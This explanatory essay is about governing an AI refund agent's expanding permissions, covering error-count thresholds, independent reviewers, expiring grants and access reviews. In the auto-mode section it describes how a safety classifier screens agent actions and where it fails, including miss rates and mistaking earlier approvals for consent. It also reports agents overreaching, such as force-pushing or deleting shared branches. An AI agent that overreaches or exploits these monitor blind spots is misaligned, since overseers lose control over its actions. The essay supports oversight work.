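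Their results also matter for firms where nothing has gone wrong yet. Once they accounted for what participants believed about the product, being responsible for the launch had no reliable effect. Less involved participants also stuck with a failing product if they had thought well of it at the start. Nine months of good results could therefore bias how everyone at the retailer interprets the first bad ones, including staff who had no part in choosing the agent.

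Competition may weaken a limit further. In three experiments with 1,229 people, *Competitive Escalation and Interventions* found that deciding in advance when to drop out of a contest did not stop people from escalating, although similar goal-setting had worked against ordinary escalation. One explanation is that calm people can't predict how they will feel during a rivalry. Learning what had happened to others did reduce escalation. Before agreeing on a condition, the retailer could have its managers read about Summer Yue's inbox and Jason Lemkin's database, particularly if a rival has just started paying refunds within seconds.

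### A law that presumes termination

The United States has tried fixed conditions on a very large scale. The Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982 covers the Department of Defense's most expensive weapons programs and sets out what must happen when their costs grow too much. The current thresholds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025), are these:

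| Breach | Growth over the current estimate | Growth over the original estimate | What the department must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% | 30% | Notify Congress |
| Critical | 25% | 50% | Notify Congress, then either end the program within 60 days or certify that it is essential to national security and explain the overrun |

Either kind of growth is enough for a breach. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, Congress later added the comparison with the original estimate because the department could avoid a breach by updating its current estimate. Suppose a program's cost grows by 14% four times, and officials revise the estimate after each increase. No single increase reaches 15%, but the total growth is 69%. Against the original estimate, the third increase causes a significant breach and the fourth a critical one.

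Creeping authority works in much the same way. Each request presents an increase over the last limit, so a firm that wants to notice the total increase should also compare the new limit with what it first granted. The retailer's request would raise the agent's limit from $50 to $500 per refund. In January the agent could pay out nothing, and under the new limit it could pay out as much as $1.5 million a month.

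Since a 2009 reform, the law has required a program with a critical breach to end unless the secretary of defense certifies it. The Congressional Research Service counted 37 breaches between 2007 and 2015, of which 24 were critical and the rest were significant breaches, which only require a report. Only four programs ended under the law, or about one for every six critical breaches, according to POGO's *Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight*, a fact sheet from a group that campaigns against government waste. The Sentinel nuclear missile program continued after its cost rose by 81%.

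POGO calls the process a box-checking exercise and wants Congress to approve any program that continues after a critical breach. The secretary of defense runs the department that asked for the weapon, so it isn't surprising that most certification decisions favor the program. But some of these programs may have been worth their higher price, so the low number of terminations can't show how many should have ended.

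The law may also make officials more careful beforehand. GAO's *DOD Cost Overruns* (2011) reports 74 breaches in a period starting in 1997, or about 5.7 a year. In the ten years from 2012, there were 24, or 2.4 a year. Fear of a breach could explain some of this fall, but so could higher initial cost estimates or a different mix of programs.

A program that continues after a critical breach generally loses its most recent official approval to move to the next stage, and the department must restructure it. A firm could copy this. If someone at the retailer insists on keeping the agent after it reaches its error limit, the agent could go back to needing approval for each refund until it qualifies again.

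### What happens when the rule is "ask me"

The closest test of rules written in advance for AI agents gave a discouraging result. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (August 2026), Ting Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven actions, such as booking a ride to the airport, were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

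One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, an AI model let some actions through and sent the rest to the participant. The third group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

The people who wrote rules blocked only 40% of the overreach, compared with 60% for people who approved each action and 54% for those who had help from the model. After adjustment, the gap between rule writers and people who approved each action was 20.1 percentage points. The gap between rule writers and those who had the model's help was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

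The rules themselves show where the protection went:

| Rule | Times participants chose it | Overreach actions it covered | Overreach actions that went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 114 | 199 | 133 |
| Never | 16 | 31 | 0 |
| Allow | 10 | 15 | 15 |

Rules set to "never" worked every time, but participants seldom chose that setting. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, and when they were asked about an overreach action, they approved it 67% of the time. People who decided on every action approved only 40% of the same seven overreach actions, and those who had help from the model approved 46%.

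It is unclear why writing rules would make people more permissive. These percentages aren't quite comparable, because people who felt strongly about an action may have chosen "never" and so removed it from the requests they saw later. But that can't fully explain the difference, because even with all three rules counted together, 60% of overreach went ahead in this group. Perhaps people who had written rules felt they had already been careful, but Yan did not collect their reasons.

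The experiment also has weaknesses. No one's real money or messages were at risk. Yan first assigned people to groups at random but later recruited extra participants only for the rules group. The extra recruitment probably did not create the result, since the gap was slightly larger (25 points) among people recruited before it began.

Coarse categories explain part of the preference for "ask". Someone who chose "never" for spending money would have blocked the ride to the airport as well as the lounge pass, and "never" rules did block 11 necessary actions. But 23 of 35 people also chose "ask" for private information, where both of the day's actions were overreach and "never" would have blocked nothing necessary. They didn't know in advance which actions would come up, and keeping the choice open probably seemed prudent.

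An "ask" rule, which requires an assistant to request approval before acting, did not reliably protect even people who already had a firm view. Before the task, participants said how they would want an assistant to handle several example actions. In 56 cases, a participant said the assistant should never take an action but then wrote an "ask" rule that covered it. In 24 of those cases, the participant approved the action when the assistant asked.

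A commitment lets a person make a later choice in advance, while they still have the judgment they want to rely on. "Never read my private messages" is a commitment because the software blocks access however reasonable the request seems at the time. "Ask me first" leaves the choice for later and settles only who will make it. By then, that person will be busier than when they wrote the rule, will see a plausible request from an assistant that has just done several useful things, and can approve it with one click. Asking still provides real oversight, since participants refused 66 of the 199 actions sent back to them, but it does not guarantee what they will decide.

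Firms write "ask" rules too, usually in more formal language. A rule such as "If errors increase, we will review the agent's access" commits the firm only to a review, not to withdrawing access. Yan studied single actions rather than the withdrawal of access, so applying the result to firms involves some guesswork. The Nunn-McCurdy Act gives some support for doing so, because a critical breach also leads to a decision by someone who may let the program continue, and most programs continued.

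### Choosing the number

A condition that takes effect automatically needs a sensible threshold, because nobody will be there to overrule a bad one. The retailer first has to choose an acceptable error rate and an unacceptable one. Suppose it accepts 0.1%, an average of three wrong refunds out of 3,000 a month, and wants to stop an agent that gets 0.4% wrong, an average of 12. Assume for now that every error is discovered and that errors are independent.

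The count will vary by chance from month to month. When errors are rare and refunds are many, the probability of exactly k errors in a month is approximately

P(k) = λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!

where λ is the average number of errors a month. This is the Poisson distribution. For an average of three, the probabilities of zero to seven errors add up to 98.8%, so the acceptable agent makes eight or more in about 1% of months. For an average of 12, they add up to only 9%, so the bad agent makes eight or more in about 91% of months.

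| Errors in a month that trigger withdrawal | Months in which an agent with a 0.1% error rate reaches the limit | Months in which an agent with a 0.4% error rate reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Nearly all |
| 3 | 58% | Nearly all |
| 5 | 18% | 99% |
| 8 | 1% | 91% |
| 12 | Less than 0.01% | 54% |

A limit of one error would lead staff to suspend an agent that was doing exactly as well as the retailer had asked. At 100 refunds a day and one error per 1,000, such an agent makes a mistake every ten days on average. If staff suspended it for a week each time to find out what went wrong, it would be out of use for 7 days in every 17, or about 41% of the time. Staff would have to handle its refunds during those weeks, and they would almost always conclude that nothing had changed.

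People would soon stop taking the alarm seriously. After the fourth or fifth pointless suspension, a manager would probably start waiving the condition, and might waive it again in the month when the agent really had got worse. A limit of eight would produce a false alarm only about once every seven years, so people would have good reason to take any alarm seriously.

Eight is a poor limit, however, whenever the average number of errors that staff count is close to six, because the count then reaches eight in about 26% of months. This could happen in several ways:

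- **The agent is only somewhat worse than it should be.** An error rate of 0.2%, the highest that the clean audit of 1,500 refunds couldn't rule out, gives an average of six. The agent would probably reach the limit eventually (the chance over six months is 83%), but it could run for some time first.
- **Staff miss half the errors.** The bad agent then makes 12 but appears to make six, so the chance of catching it in a given month falls from 91% to 26%. A limit of five would fit better, since the bad agent would reach it in 71% of months and the acceptable one in 2%.
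- **The agent handles twice as many refunds.** An acceptable agent that pays 6,000 refunds a month makes six errors on average, so a quarter of months would bring a false alarm.

Some weapons programs breached the Nunn-McCurdy cost thresholds because the Defense Department decided to buy fewer units, which raised the cost of each. The retailer could avoid a similar problem by agreeing now on how the limit will change with the number of refunds. If it waits until the agent is about to reach the limit, any adjustment will look like, and may be, an excuse for not withdrawing the agent's access.

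### Separate limits for larger refunds and serious failures

Errors on the larger refunds need to be counted separately. If the agent took over all 400 monthly claims for between $50 and $500 and got 1% wrong, it would make four errors a month on average. It would reach a limit of eight in only about 5% of months, even though its error rate was ten times what the retailer accepts. Combining these errors with those on small refunds would make the problem harder to trace, since a total of eight might give little indication of which kind of claim the agent was getting wrong.

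A limit of three errors suits these claims better. An agent with a 0.1% error rate would reach it in less than 1% of months, and one with a 1% error rate would reach it in 76%. But an agent with a 0.4% error rate would reach it in only 22%, because 400 claims are too few to reveal small differences in error rates quickly. For the first few months, the monthly cap on larger refunds would protect the retailer better than any error count.

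A limit of one does make sense for some events. If the agent exports a list of customers or pays someone who has never placed an order, the retailer shouldn't wait for seven more cases. A good agent should almost never do either, so the objection that it would keep reaching a limit of one doesn't apply here.

### Writing the condition down

The retailer's condition for small refunds might read: "If eight or more refunds paid in one calendar month prove to be wrong, a person must approve every refund from the next working day." The retailer would also have to define "wrong", for example as paid to the wrong customer, paid in the wrong amount or not allowed by the returns policy. Otherwise, in a bad month, people will argue about whether the eighth error counts.

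Counting errors by the month of payment matters because some, such as a refund for a return that turns out to be an empty box, take weeks to appear. If the October count doesn't reach eight until late November, the condition should still apply.

Once the condition is met, the agent goes back to the March arrangement, in which it prepared refunds and a person approved them, rather than being switched off. This makes withdrawal cheaper for the retailer and less embarrassing for the sponsor, who can keep the agent and the months of work put into its instructions. If the payment platform can require approval for an agent's refunds, the change might involve only one setting, which software could switch automatically when the count reaches eight. Someone would then have to act for the agent to continue without approval, whereas under most arrangements it continues unless someone intervenes.

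The sponsor knows the agent best and should help choose the number, but Boulding and colleagues' results are a reason to have someone else set and apply it. The grant should also have an end date, because a condition based on errors won't remove access that the agent no longer uses.

The retailer may want an exception, for instance if a faulty update to the order system caused all eight errors and engineers have already fixed it. It should list the permitted exceptions in the condition itself and require a written explanation for each one. If the sponsor thinks eight is too low, September is a good time to say so, because the retailer can then discuss which error rates it would accept without having a particular failure to excuse.

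## Giving the decision to someone who did not sponsor the agent

Someone at the retailer has to answer the request for a $500 limit, and someone will have to apply the withdrawal condition in a bad month. The sponsor knows the agent best but has the most to defend. Researchers who study escalation have long recommended giving the next decision to someone who didn't make the first one. Experiments offer patchy support for this advice. Bank records support it better, though they also suggest that a new decision-maker's independence wears off.

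### Why the first decision might bias the next

A new decision-maker may still back a failing choice if they preferred that option all along. Staw argued in 1976 that people do so to justify themselves, a motive that someone new to the decision should not have. *Preference-based escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009) reports two experiments in which responsibility had no effect beyond that of preference. Participants who had not made the first choice but agreed with it reinvested about as much as those who had made it.

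If escalation comes from self-justification, the retailer can give the decision to almost anyone except the sponsor. But if it comes from a preference for the agent, a colleague who spent January urging others to buy it is no better a choice than the sponsor, even if that colleague did not approve the purchase.

Tests have not settled whether handing over the decision works. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) repeated and extended Staw's experiment in *Does change of responsibility reduce escalating commitment?* FORRT records the outcome as mixed, and the first of their two experiments found no evidence of "temporal stability", or persistence over time. *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, by Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, tested the advice in a working organization and found conditional support for separating the two decisions. In Boulding and colleagues' product-launch research,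 a new decision-maker reduced the bias but did not remove it.

### Newcomers who sympathize with the sponsor

A newcomer may also take on the original decision-maker's commitment. In *Vicarious Entrapment*, Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2009) told 55 students that someone called BG had invested $5 million in a division that then did worse than the alternative. Students who had imagined BG's thoughts and feelings gave that division more of the next $10 million than students who had been told to stay objective.

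In a second experiment, 54 students reviewed an employee who had performed badly after someone else hired him. Those who had taken the hiring manager's perspective were more generous with his pay and vacation. In a third experiment, 33 economics students put more into a stranger's failing choice if they had just written about working with others rather than alone.

The differences were moderate to large, but the groups were small and two of the three results only narrowly reached statistical significance. Each experiment compared two kinds of newcomer and left out the person who had made the original choice, so the results can't show that a sympathetic newcomer is as biased as a sponsor. They do give the retailer a reason not to ask a colleague who sits next to the sponsor and has heard about the late nights spent fixing the agent. Gunia and colleagues recommend bringing in true outsiders.

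### Banks that changed the person in charge

Banks face a similar decision when a borrower gets into trouble. They can set money aside for the expected loss (a provision) and later write the loan off. Executives who approved the loan have a reason to delay both. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, studied 132 California banks over nine years and found that turnover among senior executives predicted both provisions and write-offs. The reverse was not true, which makes it less likely that the banks were replacing executives after losses came to light.

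But new executives may have other reasons to recognize losses. If they act early, they can blame their predecessors, and their own later results will look better. A new owner might also replace the executives and clean up the accounts at the same time. And more write-offs don't necessarily mean better decisions, because some troubled borrowers recover.

Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, provide stronger evidence about motives. They studied a multinational bank's loan officers in Argentina, where policy recommended that an officer keep a borrower for no more than three years. Officers rated each borrower's risk from 1 (the safest) to 5. At the end of an officer's second year with a borrower, borrowers rated 2 were no more likely to default than those rated 1, after controlling for other banks' ratings of the same firms. At the end of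 the third year, when a handover was likely, the difference was 28 percentage points.

Officers therefore reported more accurately before anyone replaced them. Their reports changed in the same way even when the borrower ended up staying with the same officer. Ratings that a computer calculated from borrowers' accounts and repayment history did not show this change, so it probably wasn't due to changes in the borrowers.

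Career incentives seem to explain this. An officer who downgraded a borrower in the third year went on to manage about 15% fewer firms, but the damage to the officer's career was two to four times as large if a successor exposed the problem. A new officer who reported bad news in the first six months suffered no such damage.

The retailer could use the same incentive by announcing now that another manager will take responsibility for the agent's results in March. The sponsor would then have a reason to report doubtful refunds before a successor finds them. But whoever approves the $500 limit will also become responsible for it, and a year later may be just as reluctant to say it is going badly, so the next decision about the limit should go to yet another person.

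The timing of a handover also matters. *Banking on commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) found that closer monitoring and new decision-makers both reduced escalation in commercial lending. However, some decision-makers resisted downgrading risky borrowers, perhaps because a downgrade would have brought more scrutiny. If the retailer took decisions away from the sponsor only after the sponsor reported a problem, the sponsor would have a similar reason to keep quiet. A handover on a fixed date would avoid this.

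### What newcomers don't know

*Do Relationships Matter?* (Drexler and Schoar, 2014) found that borrowers whose loan officers were on leave were less likely to get new loans from the bank and more likely to apply elsewhere. These effects depended partly on whether the officer had an incentive to pass on what they knew. Someone new to the retailer's agent might likewise refuse a sensible request because nobody had explained it.

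A newcomer could also be too quick to stop. According to a project description from the German research funder DFG, remedies for escalation may lead people to end projects that would have succeeded despite early setbacks. The retailer can reduce this risk by giving the newcomer the list of the agent's access, the audit and the claims that staff disagreed about, so that they don't have to trust the sponsor's account or start from nothing.

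### Candidates for the decision

The retailer has several options besides the sponsor:

| Who decides | What they know | What they gain from approving | How they may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another manager | Budgets, customers and the cost of wrong refunds | Perhaps lower costs and a colleague's goodwill | Siding with the sponsor |
| Security team | What each credential can reach | Very little, and they may get the blame for a breach | Refusing useful access, or missing errors in how the agent applies the returns policy |
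| Rotating reviewer | The written record | Little at first, but they have a decision to defend afterwards | Lacking background, or leaving a problem for the next reviewer |
| Automated approver | The instructions and actions that its designers let it see | Nothing, though its vendor may benefit from fewer interruptions | Misreading what someone has authorized |

Security staff have the least reason to favor the agent, but they may be biased against it. If they get blamed for every breach and get no credit for faster refunds, refusing is the safe choice for them. They are better placed to confirm what the payment key allows than to decide whether customers should wait a day for a $200 refund.

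*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends role separation, meaning that nobody who benefits from an agent's output also oversees it. This rules out others besides the sponsor. For example, a support director with a target for cutting staff costs would be a poor choice, even if they had never seen the agent. The paper also recommends rewarding careful oversight and removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny.

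Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation too, but for a different reason from the bank's. The bank's rule changed who was responsible for a borrower, which encouraged officers to be honest. Mitchell and colleagues want people to move between tasks, or between working with an agent and without one, so that they stay alert and keep their skills. Someone who regularly decides refund claims by hand will probably be better at spotting a bad one.

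The paper reviews earlier research and does not test its proposals. It supports rotation partly with a 1996 study of people monitoring automated systems, and it follows a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues on effective oversight in arguing for role separation. The bank studies come closer to testing what happens when responsibility passes to someone else, but they involved loans rather than agents.

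The paper also suggests that reviewers record their own judgment before they see a recommendation. This prevents anchoring, the pull of a number or opinion that someone has already heard. The retailer could easily try this by having its reviewer read the audit and write down an acceptable limit before learning that the sponsor wants $500. If the reviewer writes $100, the two of them have a specific difference to discuss.

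Separating roles is much harder for people who work alone. A developer using a coding agent is often the same person who chose it, benefits from its work and approves its actions, and has no finance manager to ask. An automated approver is most attractive in that situation.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Auto mode doesn't check every action. According to Anthropic, it immediately allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, and edits to files inside the project, which the user can review later. The user's saved rules still apply, but auto mode drops those it recognizes as very broad, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let some of the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier.

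Everything else goes to the classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's tests. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking. If it decides to block, it reviews the same material again with step-by-step reasoning and may let the action through.

The classifier checks the action against more than 20 rules about what to block, such as mass deletion or turning off logs, then a list of exceptions, and then what the user asked for. Anything the agent chose to do by itself counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. Suppose a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning separate lines of work on the code, and the agent tries to delete branches from the shared server. The classifier should block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

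The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and it removes the tool results because they might contain an attacker's instructions. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse on Anthropic's test of overreach. A version that received only the actions missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things the user had clearly requested.

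A human reviewer could reasonably work the way the classifier does, because the reviewer needs to know what the firm wants and what the agent has done more than how enthusiastic the sponsor is. The drawback is that if the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode stops the agent and prompts the user. If no user is available, it ends the session.

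### The errors it makes

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary use of Claude Code, 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach let through | Artificial leaks let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

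The second stage prevents hundreds of unnecessary blocks per 10,000 actions, but lets through more than twice as much real overreach. At the final rates, if 20 of 10,000 actions were overreach, the classifier would stop about 17 of them, miss three, and block about 40 harmless actions.

The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from about nine misses in 52 actions, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample may also be too easy, since Anthropic took it from cases that an employee had refused or that were flagged afterwards, which leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

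Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for people who carefully approve every action. The second group may be small, since only 13.6% of paid testers in a later Anthropic study refused a clearly dangerous command. That study used planted commands rather than real overreach, so its result isn't directly comparable with those for auto mode's classifier. Still, a classifier that stops most overreach could easily do better than a tired person.

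In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as consent. A user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent might then force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The request is related to the force-push but doesn't authorize it. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action once, and the classifier treated that as permission for the next one. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no fix worth its side effects.

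People make the same mistake when they expand an agent's authority little by little. At the retailer, managers could easily treat their earlier approval of small refunds as a reason to allow refunds ten times as large. An automated approver prone to the same mistake would be a poor safeguard against that reasoning.

### Approving an action or approving a grant

Auto mode decides whether an action fits what the user asked for, but not whether the agent should hold a credential, how much it may spend in a month, or whether the firm still needs it to do the job. An automated approver could check all 3,000 of the retailer's monthly refunds and correctly approve each one, even though nobody had agreed to a possible total of $150,000. It would also miss the forgotten mailing list key, because an unused credential produces no actions to check.

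People still make those larger decisions when they set up auto mode, sometimes without realizing it. Users can tell the classifier which websites, storage and internal services to trust. By default, it trusts only the code repository the agent is working in. If someone adds the company's customer database to that list, the classifier is more likely to let the agent send data there in every later session. A sponsor who controls the list still decides how much freedom the agent has, however independent the classifier is. Even the removal of broad saved rules depends on a list that Anthropic's engineers wrote in advance, and Anthropic acknowledges that any such list will be incomplete.

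The retailer couldn't simply copy Claude Code's design for its refunds, either. The person typing in Claude Code is normally entitled to give the agent orders, but in customer support that person is a customer and might be a thief. An approver that treated the customer's messages as authorization would grant a refund to anyone who clearly asked for one, so the retailer would have to use its returns policy in place of the user's wishes. The approver would also need the order records, which Claude Code's classifier wouldn't receive because they are tool results.

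The retailer could instead have a finance manager with no target for automating refunds decide on the limit, after the security team has confirmed what the payment key allows. An automated approver could then check individual refunds within that limit. The sponsor would supply the audit and answer questions, but not make the decision. In a company of five people, everyone may benefit from the agent, so the most independent person available might be an outside accountant who spends an hour every few months reviewing the list of what the agent can access.

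## Making access expire unless it is renewed

An end date would have removed the retailer's forgotten mailing list key, but a withdrawal condition based on errors never would have. Since the 1980s, companies have funded new products in a similar way, releasing money in stages so that each team has to justify the next installment. Their experience suggests that setting an end date is much easier than getting people to think seriously about renewal.

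### How a stage gate works

The best-known version is Stage-Gate, which the business professor Robert Cooper developed. A company divides a project into stages, such as development and launch, and holds a meeting called a gate before each one. The team brings evidence that the company specified in advance, and a named group of managers judges it against written criteria. In an example from Cooper, each manager scores the project on a short list of criteria, and the project needs 65 points out of 100 to pass. If the managers approve the project, they commit people and money to the next stage only.

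Cooper and Edgett (2012), in *Best Practices in the Idea-to-Launch Process and Its Governance*, list five possible outcomes, which translate fairly directly to agents:

| Outcome | For a project | For an agent's grant |
|---|---|---|
| Go | Fund the next stage and set a date for the next gate | Renew the grant until a new end date |
| Kill | Stop all work and spending | End the grant |
| Hold | Wait, because the timing is wrong or better projects need the resources | Suspend the grant until the firm needs it |
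| Recycle | Send the team back for missing or poor evidence | Let the grant lapse until the sponsor supplies the evidence |
| Conditional go | Approve the project if certain things happen | Renew the grant if, for example, the agent gets its own account |

Cooper also proposes that managers divide a project's expected value by the working days still needed to finish it, which leaves out sunk costs. If customers dislike an early prototype, the expected value falls, and managers can call an emergency meeting instead of waiting for the next gate.

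That measure would mislead a firm deciding on access, because renewing a grant takes almost no work and nearly any benefit would look worthwhile by comparison. The retailer has to weigh the benefit against the losses the agent could cause.

### Whether gates stop weak projects

Cooper and Edgett surveyed 211 businesses and found that in about half of them, gate meetings did not produce decisions. Managers used the meetings to catch up on the project, and some of them often didn't attend. Among the best-performing businesses, 85% had written criteria for continuing or stopping, compared with about a quarter of the worst.

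This is weak evidence that written criteria improve results. The same people described their firm's practices and rated its performance, and only about 27 businesses counted as best performers. Successful firms may also have more time for formal meetings. Both researchers run companies that promote Stage-Gate, although that makes their unfavorable findings about gates in general more credible.

Cooper writes that managers rarely use the option to stop a project, and that in many firms he investigated, nobody had ever intended to stop one after it started. McKinsey's *Make milestones matter with ‘decision gates’* also reports that ordinary gates rarely delay or halt funding. Cooper cites an estimate that only one in four projects entering full development becomes a commercial success, which suggests that the low number of cancellations is not due to firms choosing their projects well.

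Venture capital is a harder test, because investors' own profits depend on stopping in time. They usually fund a start-up in rounds, and the money runs out unless someone agrees to another. *Throwing good money after bad?* (Guler, 2007) examined American venture capital investments from 1989 to 2004 and found that firms became less likely to stop as they took part in more rounds, even though the expected returns were falling. Guler suggests that office politics and pressure from other investors contributed. People can therefore renew funding too often even when it ends by default.

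*Inside Rounds and VC Returns* (Rhodes-Kropf, 2015) reports that companies did worse after venture capital rounds funded entirely by existing investors than after rounds that attracted new ones. New investors may have avoided companies that were already weak, but in that case their refusal was a useful warning. If nobody outside the sponsor's department will support renewing an agent's access, the firm should probably take that as a warning too.

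Other critics think gates serve the wrong purpose. PDMA's *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World* argues that gates date from a time when development was slow and expensive, but firms can now use AI to build and test a prototype in days. Gates should therefore help firms learn quickly instead of trying to perfect each investment decision. This approach suits the retailer's trial of larger refunds, which is partly meant to find out how customers will behave. But the trial uses real money, so the retailer still needs to set an end date.

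### Access for one task

The shortest grant of access lasts for a single task. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, published by the network company Cloudflare, describes how this could work. A person writes a template for each kind of task. An accounting agent's template, for example, might let it read three tables and post to one channel. When a task starts, software issues a credential for only those actions that the template lists and that both the agent and the person who started the task are allowed to take. The credential expires by the time the task ends, and the software refuses anything the template doesn't list.

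The software also looks for permissions that have gone unused across many successful tasks and suggests removing them. If the agent repeatedly fails because it lacks a permission, the software can suggest adding it. A person decides in both cases, because an unused permission may be there for a rare emergency, and an attacker could repeat a forbidden request until it looked routine. Any change applies only to later tasks.

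For the retailer, a credential could allow one refund of up to $50 on one order and expire after ten minutes, so a thief would have little time to use it. But the retailer would have to write the templates and send all the agent's actions through software that checks them, which is a lot of work for a small firm.

One-task grants can also hide a standing grant. The software could issue 3,000 credentials in a month, each expiring on time, and the agent could still pay out $150,000. The template that allows these grants stays in force until someone changes it, so it needs an end date too.

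### End dates and access reviews

An end date is simpler. The retailer can issue a payment key that stops working on a certain day, or schedule a program to remove the permission. The main drawback is that useful work stops if someone forgets to renew. A firm that puts short end dates on everything will also create a stream of renewal requests that its managers will get used to approving.

An access review requires an accurate list of what each agent can do, and access normally continues unless the reviewer removes it. A decision to remove access may not take effect quickly. In a survey by Zluri, which sells software for managing access, respondents' second-biggest difficulty was changing permissions in each application after the review. Among organizations that did everything by hand, 41% missed their deadlines, compared with 18% of those that had fully automated the process. An end date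 avoids the extra step of changing permissions after a review because the removal is already scheduled.

Firms can combine end dates with periodic reviews. Zluri recommends end dates for sensitive access and periodic reviews for everything else, including access granted before the firm started using end dates. Reviewers can also catch grants that people renew out of habit.

### How often reviews remove anything

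Regulators require many firms to review their employees' access, so there is some evidence about how well these reviews work. In *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024), ten specialists estimated that about 23% of permissions in medium and large organizations were unnecessary. The paper also cites a real review in which managers removed only 1.2%.

Those figures come from different sources, and the 23% is only an informed guess. A summary of the *2025 State of IGA Survey Report* (2025), an industry survey, gives a much higher removal rate, with over half of organizations revoking more than 10% of permissions. The summary doesn't explain how respondents counted, and a firm could reach 10% by closing former employees' accounts without questioning any of its current employees' permissions. Removal rates probably vary widely between firms, so a firm should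 measure its own.

Besides fearing that something might break, managers have other work to do. Large organizations may have more than 100,000 permissions to check. In an experiment by Baumer and colleagues, people took about 8 seconds per decision on average. At that pace, 100,000 decisions would take roughly 230 hours.

Some managers approve everything at once. SecurityWeek describes firms that responded by removing the "select all" button, which slows bulk approval but doesn't help anyone make a better decision. One of Baumer's specialists required a written note for each permission, and a reviewer filled every box with question marks.

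Baumer and colleagues tested whether a different default would help. They asked 102 participants, mostly students, to review 160 permissions, half of them unnecessary, in an imaginary marketing department. Participants had a document that explained what each team needed. For one group the software preselected "keep" for every permission, for another it preselected "remove", and for the third it preselected nothing.

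| Starting choice | Permissions kept | Share of kept permissions that were unnecessary | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 58.7% | 20.8% | 19 minutes |
| None | 57.8% | 21.0% | 26 minutes |
| Remove | 51.8% | 22.9% | 21 minutes |

When the default was "remove", people removed more permissions, including more that staff needed, but the access they kept had no smaller a share of unneeded permissions. One person in that group removed everything, and one person in the "keep" group kept everything. A default can therefore change how much access reviewers keep without improving their choice of what to keep. Reviewers need to know what the access is for to make that choice better.

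A limit on the number of approvals might help when reviewers are overloaded. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) proposes one for systems in which agents draft changes to data policies and people approve them. Each person can approve only so many risky changes in a given period, and the rest wait in a queue whose length everyone can see. Managers would then notice that they had too few reviewers, a problem that bulk approval hides. Under the proposal, reviewers also see only what has changed since the last version. When they review an agent's access, they should see its total access as well, because an agent's authority can grow through changes that each look small.

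### Permissions that users can't take back

Ending a grant also requires software that allows it. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined 21 systems, mostly from research papers, that let individual users influence what an agent may do. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. Two other systems learned rules from the user's past choices but offered no way to undo them.

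Some of the 21 systems may have little access to revoke. Five infer a policy from the user's request or other context instead of asking the user to set one, and a policy that lasts for one task expires without anyone revoking it. For systems that save a user's choice, however, Michael and Roesner object to the assumption that one decision will suit every later situation.

They also tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026, and most let users change permissions over time. An exception was Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, where users could not withdraw access to a folder within the app once they had granted it. New sessions started without that access, but old sessions stayed in the app's history and still had it if the user reopened them. As far as the researchers could tell, users could end the access permanently only through the computer's operating system or by uninstalling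 the app.

ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode took the opposite approach. It asked about every action that needed permission, and users could not approve any in advance. They had no standing grants to forget, but they had to answer many more requests. These products change quickly, so any of this may have changed since the tests.

Claude Code's auto mode temporarily removes some access automatically. Anthropic explains that the very broad rules it drops, such as permission to run any shell command, stay in the user's saved settings and apply again as soon as the user leaves auto mode. A user who approved all Python programs in March and leaves auto mode in September gets that permission back without making a new decision. A review of the agent's access should therefore cover all saved rules, including inactive ones.

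### What people do when a grant is about to lapse

People often accept whatever will happen if they do nothing, so access that expires unless someone renews it should often lapse. But four experiments in *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment* (Feldman and Wong, 2018) suggest that this may not hold after bad news.

Participants read a version of Arkes and Blumer's radar question in which they had started the project themselves, and the company had spent half of the $10 million budget when a competitor launched a better product. Some participants read that the project would end unless they took action to authorize more money. Others read that it would continue unless they took action to stop it. Everyone then rated their willingness to continue from 0 to 100:

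| Participants | Project ends unless they act | Project continues unless they act |
|---|---|---|
| 82 students in Hong Kong | 57 | 40 |
| 166 Americans online | 54 | 45 |
| 198 Americans online | 50 | 39 |
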